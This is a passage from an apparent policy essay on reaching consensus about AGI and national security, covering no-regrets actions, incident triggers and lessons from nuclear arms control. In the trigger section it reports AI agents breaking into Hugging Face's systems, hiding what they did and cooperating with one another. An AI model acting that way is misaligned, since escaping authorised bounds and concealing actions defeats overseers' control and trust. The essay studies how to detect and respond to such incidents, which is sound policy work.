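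It may also leave some people out. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* takes no position on when AGI will arrive but treats AI that matches or exceeds people as a credible possibility. The IST respondents who consider AGI a useless idea for policy would object to starting from that premise.

### Actions that suit any forecast

Participants in the Capitol meeting tried to avoid that objection by looking for "no-regrets" actions, steps worth taking whether AI advances quickly or stalls. The Federation of American Scientists reports strong agreement on the idea, though it drew up the final list itself and participants did not necessarily endorse every item. The Future of Life Institute funded both the meeting and the IST survey, so the two are less independent than they appear.

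Applying the idea strictly would mean asking what use each step would have if AI falls short of expectations, and how that step might go wrong. The answers below are illustrative.

| Proposed step | Value if AI progress stalls | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of advanced AI | Catches unreliable software before the armed forces rely on it | Officials trust a weak test |
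| War games and contingency plans | Practice for ordinary cyberattacks | Everyone prepares for the wrong crisis |
| A trusted channel for companies to report incidents | Warns of ordinary security flaws | Companies gain influence over the officials they brief |
| A coordination centre modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center | Small | It takes experts from agencies that have too few |
| Closer coordination with allies | A steadier supply of chips | Consultation slows an urgent decision |

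Testing and planning are the strongest proposals because they cost little compared with data centres or submarines, and the planner and the negotiator could both use the results. The coordination centre is the most doubtful, because its value depends heavily on AI becoming dangerous enough to require one.

People can agree on this list partly because it leaves out the question of whether to race. Participants rejected a Manhattan Project for AI, but there are many other ways to race. They rejected it because the original relied on secrecy and government control, while private companies around the world now do most of the work on AI.

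For some choices, no option suits every forecast. The Canadian workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* lists two dangers of this kind: decline from adopting AI too slowly, and people gradually losing their role in decisions from adopting it too much. In some of those futures, a government will regret whatever pace it picks. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) therefore urges leaders to be ready to change their plans, whether they are bullish or bearish. To do that quickly, they need to decide beforehand what would make them change.

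### Agreeing on a trigger without agreeing on the odds

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that, because experts disagree so much about acceptable risk, it may be more urgent to decide which actions should be off-limits whatever the odds. Their respondents found that there was no process for acting on warning signs. A trigger, which ties a particular response to a particular event, would also supply that process.

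People who disagree about the odds may find a trigger easier to accept than a policy for today. Suppose a country promises to suspend a project for a month if a trigger is met, and the suspension would mean a loss of 10 points. The planner sees a 2 percent chance that the trigger will ever be met, so he expects an average loss of 0.2 points from the promise. The negotiator puts the chance at 40 percent and is glad to have the promise in writing.

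Different values still limit what they can agree on. With the risk limits from the earlier example, 10 percent for the planner and 1 percent for the negotiator, both would want to stop only after an incident that pushed both their estimates above 10 percent. They can therefore agree on a very disruptive response only if the incident that triggers it is alarming, and after milder incidents they can agree only on responses that disrupt little enough for the planner to accept.

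Here is how one trigger might work. The numbers are invented, but a real rule would need to fill in each line.

| Part of the rule | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Indicator | An AI agent runs commands on a computer outside its authorised area, without the owner's permission, in a test or in ordinary use |
| Report | The developer tells a federal office and its outside evaluator within 24 hours |
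| Judges | One government tester, one outside evaluator and one independent expert, all with security clearances, decide by majority within 72 hours; if they miss the deadline, the trigger counts as met |
| First response | The developer saves its records and suspends the model's autonomous work for seven days |
| Second response | If agents hid what they did or many of them cooperated, the suspension continues and Washington alerts Beijing |
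| End | Work resumes after outsiders repeat the test three times without an escape, or after 60 days unless the president extends the suspension |

The first entry into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 would have met the indicator, and the agents' concealment and cooperation would have triggered the second response. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this rule covers tests. It would probably have missed the signs OpenAI saw weeks earlier, unless those signs also involved computers the agents were not supposed to access.

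The 60-day limit is there because the planner would worry that China might keep working during an open-ended pause. The negotiator might reply that a dangerous model doesn't become safe just because 60 days have passed. They could settle on a limit that the president has to lift or extend in public.

The first response should be mild because some alarms will be false. Suppose developers report 50 incidents a year, two are serious, and the judges wrongly confirm a tenth of the other 48. That makes an average of 4.8 false alarms a year. If each one suspended work for seven days, the companies would together lose about 34 days of work a year. At 30 days each, they would lose 144, and the planner would say the rule amounts to a ban.

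Companies also need a reason to report incidents. The Federation of American Scientists suggests secure channels for disclosing them without fear of an unclear or punitive response. A developer that promptly reported an escape might face the suspension but no fine, while one that hid it would face both.

This requires agreement on who counts as an honest judge, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Both sides may find it hard to agree on a judge after the government's dispute with Anthropic over military use.

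### How arms control thinkers did it

Security experts have built agreement across deep political differences before. In late 1958, American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The talks failed, largely because the Western side wanted to discuss technical inspection and the Soviet side disarmament, but in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

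Much of the thinking behind that treaty took shape in between. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants. Enemies could therefore cooperate on military matters to make war less likely, limit its damage and spend less preparing for it. This could mean keeping some weapons, such as missile submarines. Both hawks and doves could support this kind of arms control, hawks as good strategy and doves as a start.

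The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how these ideas became policy in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). In his account, a group of American experts worked out the theory, the US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. He found that the group consisted of several factions, united mainly by what they opposed. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that experts can influence policy without agreeing on everything.

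Persuading Moscow took years. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued for limits on missile defences at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected the idea that defending one's own people could be harmful. Adler's account may also overstate the influence of ideas. By 1972, the United States was building a missile defence of its own, so Soviet leaders had an obvious interest in limiting it.

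The biggest difference today is that there may be less time. About 14 years passed between the failed talks and the treaty. An effort that began in 2026 and took as long would finish in 2040, eight years after the typical IST respondent expects AGI. An essay summarised in RAND's *Research and Commentary* argues that AGI strategy will not have the time to adapt that nuclear strategy had. It suggests that the United States and its rivals may have to deliberately create the room for manoeuvre that nuclear strategists took for granted. Even the 14 years before the treaty were nearly too long, since they included the Cuban missile crisis, and Pruet and colleagues say the world survived that period partly through luck.

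The other large difference between AI and nuclear weapons is ownership. Once the Kennedy administration accepted an idea about nuclear weapons, it could apply it to every American warhead, because the government owned them all. Pruet and colleagues think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country. Participants in the Capitol meeting thought competition between companies was driving the race more than any state plan was. Even if security officials reached a consensus, they would therefore have to persuade or bind people who don't work for them.

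Ideas travel faster now than in 1961, when an American strategist who wanted to know what Soviet experts thought might have had to wait for the next conference. RAND published its common-ground paper on 9 March 2026, and Fudan's Chinese version was out by 30 March. But a translation is only the beginning of what Adler described, and AI changes so quickly that even three weeks is a long delay.

### When agreement comes too soon

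Experts can also agree on something false. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs concluded in Geneva that about 180 monitoring posts could reliably detect underground nuclear explosions down to about five kilotons. That autumn, new American tests showed that such explosions gave weaker signals than the scientists had assumed. American researchers then worked out that exploding a bomb in a large cavity would make it even harder to detect. Soviet negotiators suspected a trick, and the test ban treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests.

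Security officials can agree and still be badly wrong. In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A consensus on AI could also be wrong, for example if experts all expected AGI in 2032 and the government planned its defence budget around that date. When experts disagree, a government has some reason to prepare for more than one outcome.

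Seeking agreement can also become an excuse to wait. Pruet and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about AI has already led to inaction and perhaps to "a period of false stability", in which nothing seems urgent because nobody is sure. A president who insisted on consensus before replacing vulnerable encryption would give rivals more time to collect messages they may later be able to read.

These are good arguments against asking experts to agree on a forecast, but weaker ones against asking them to agree on how to test one. The planner and the negotiator could jointly design a study of sensor research, write down what each expects it to find, and set a date to review the results. The 1958 scientists would have lost much less if their report had specified which new measurements would be grounds for reopening it.

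Recording dissent helps too, though the Iraq estimate shows that it isn't enough. The Energy Department, which had centrifuge experts in its laboratories, doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for a nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts found the case for a revived programme inadequate. The estimate included both objections. For AI, a rule could require the president's staff to write a page on what the government would do if the dissenters were right.
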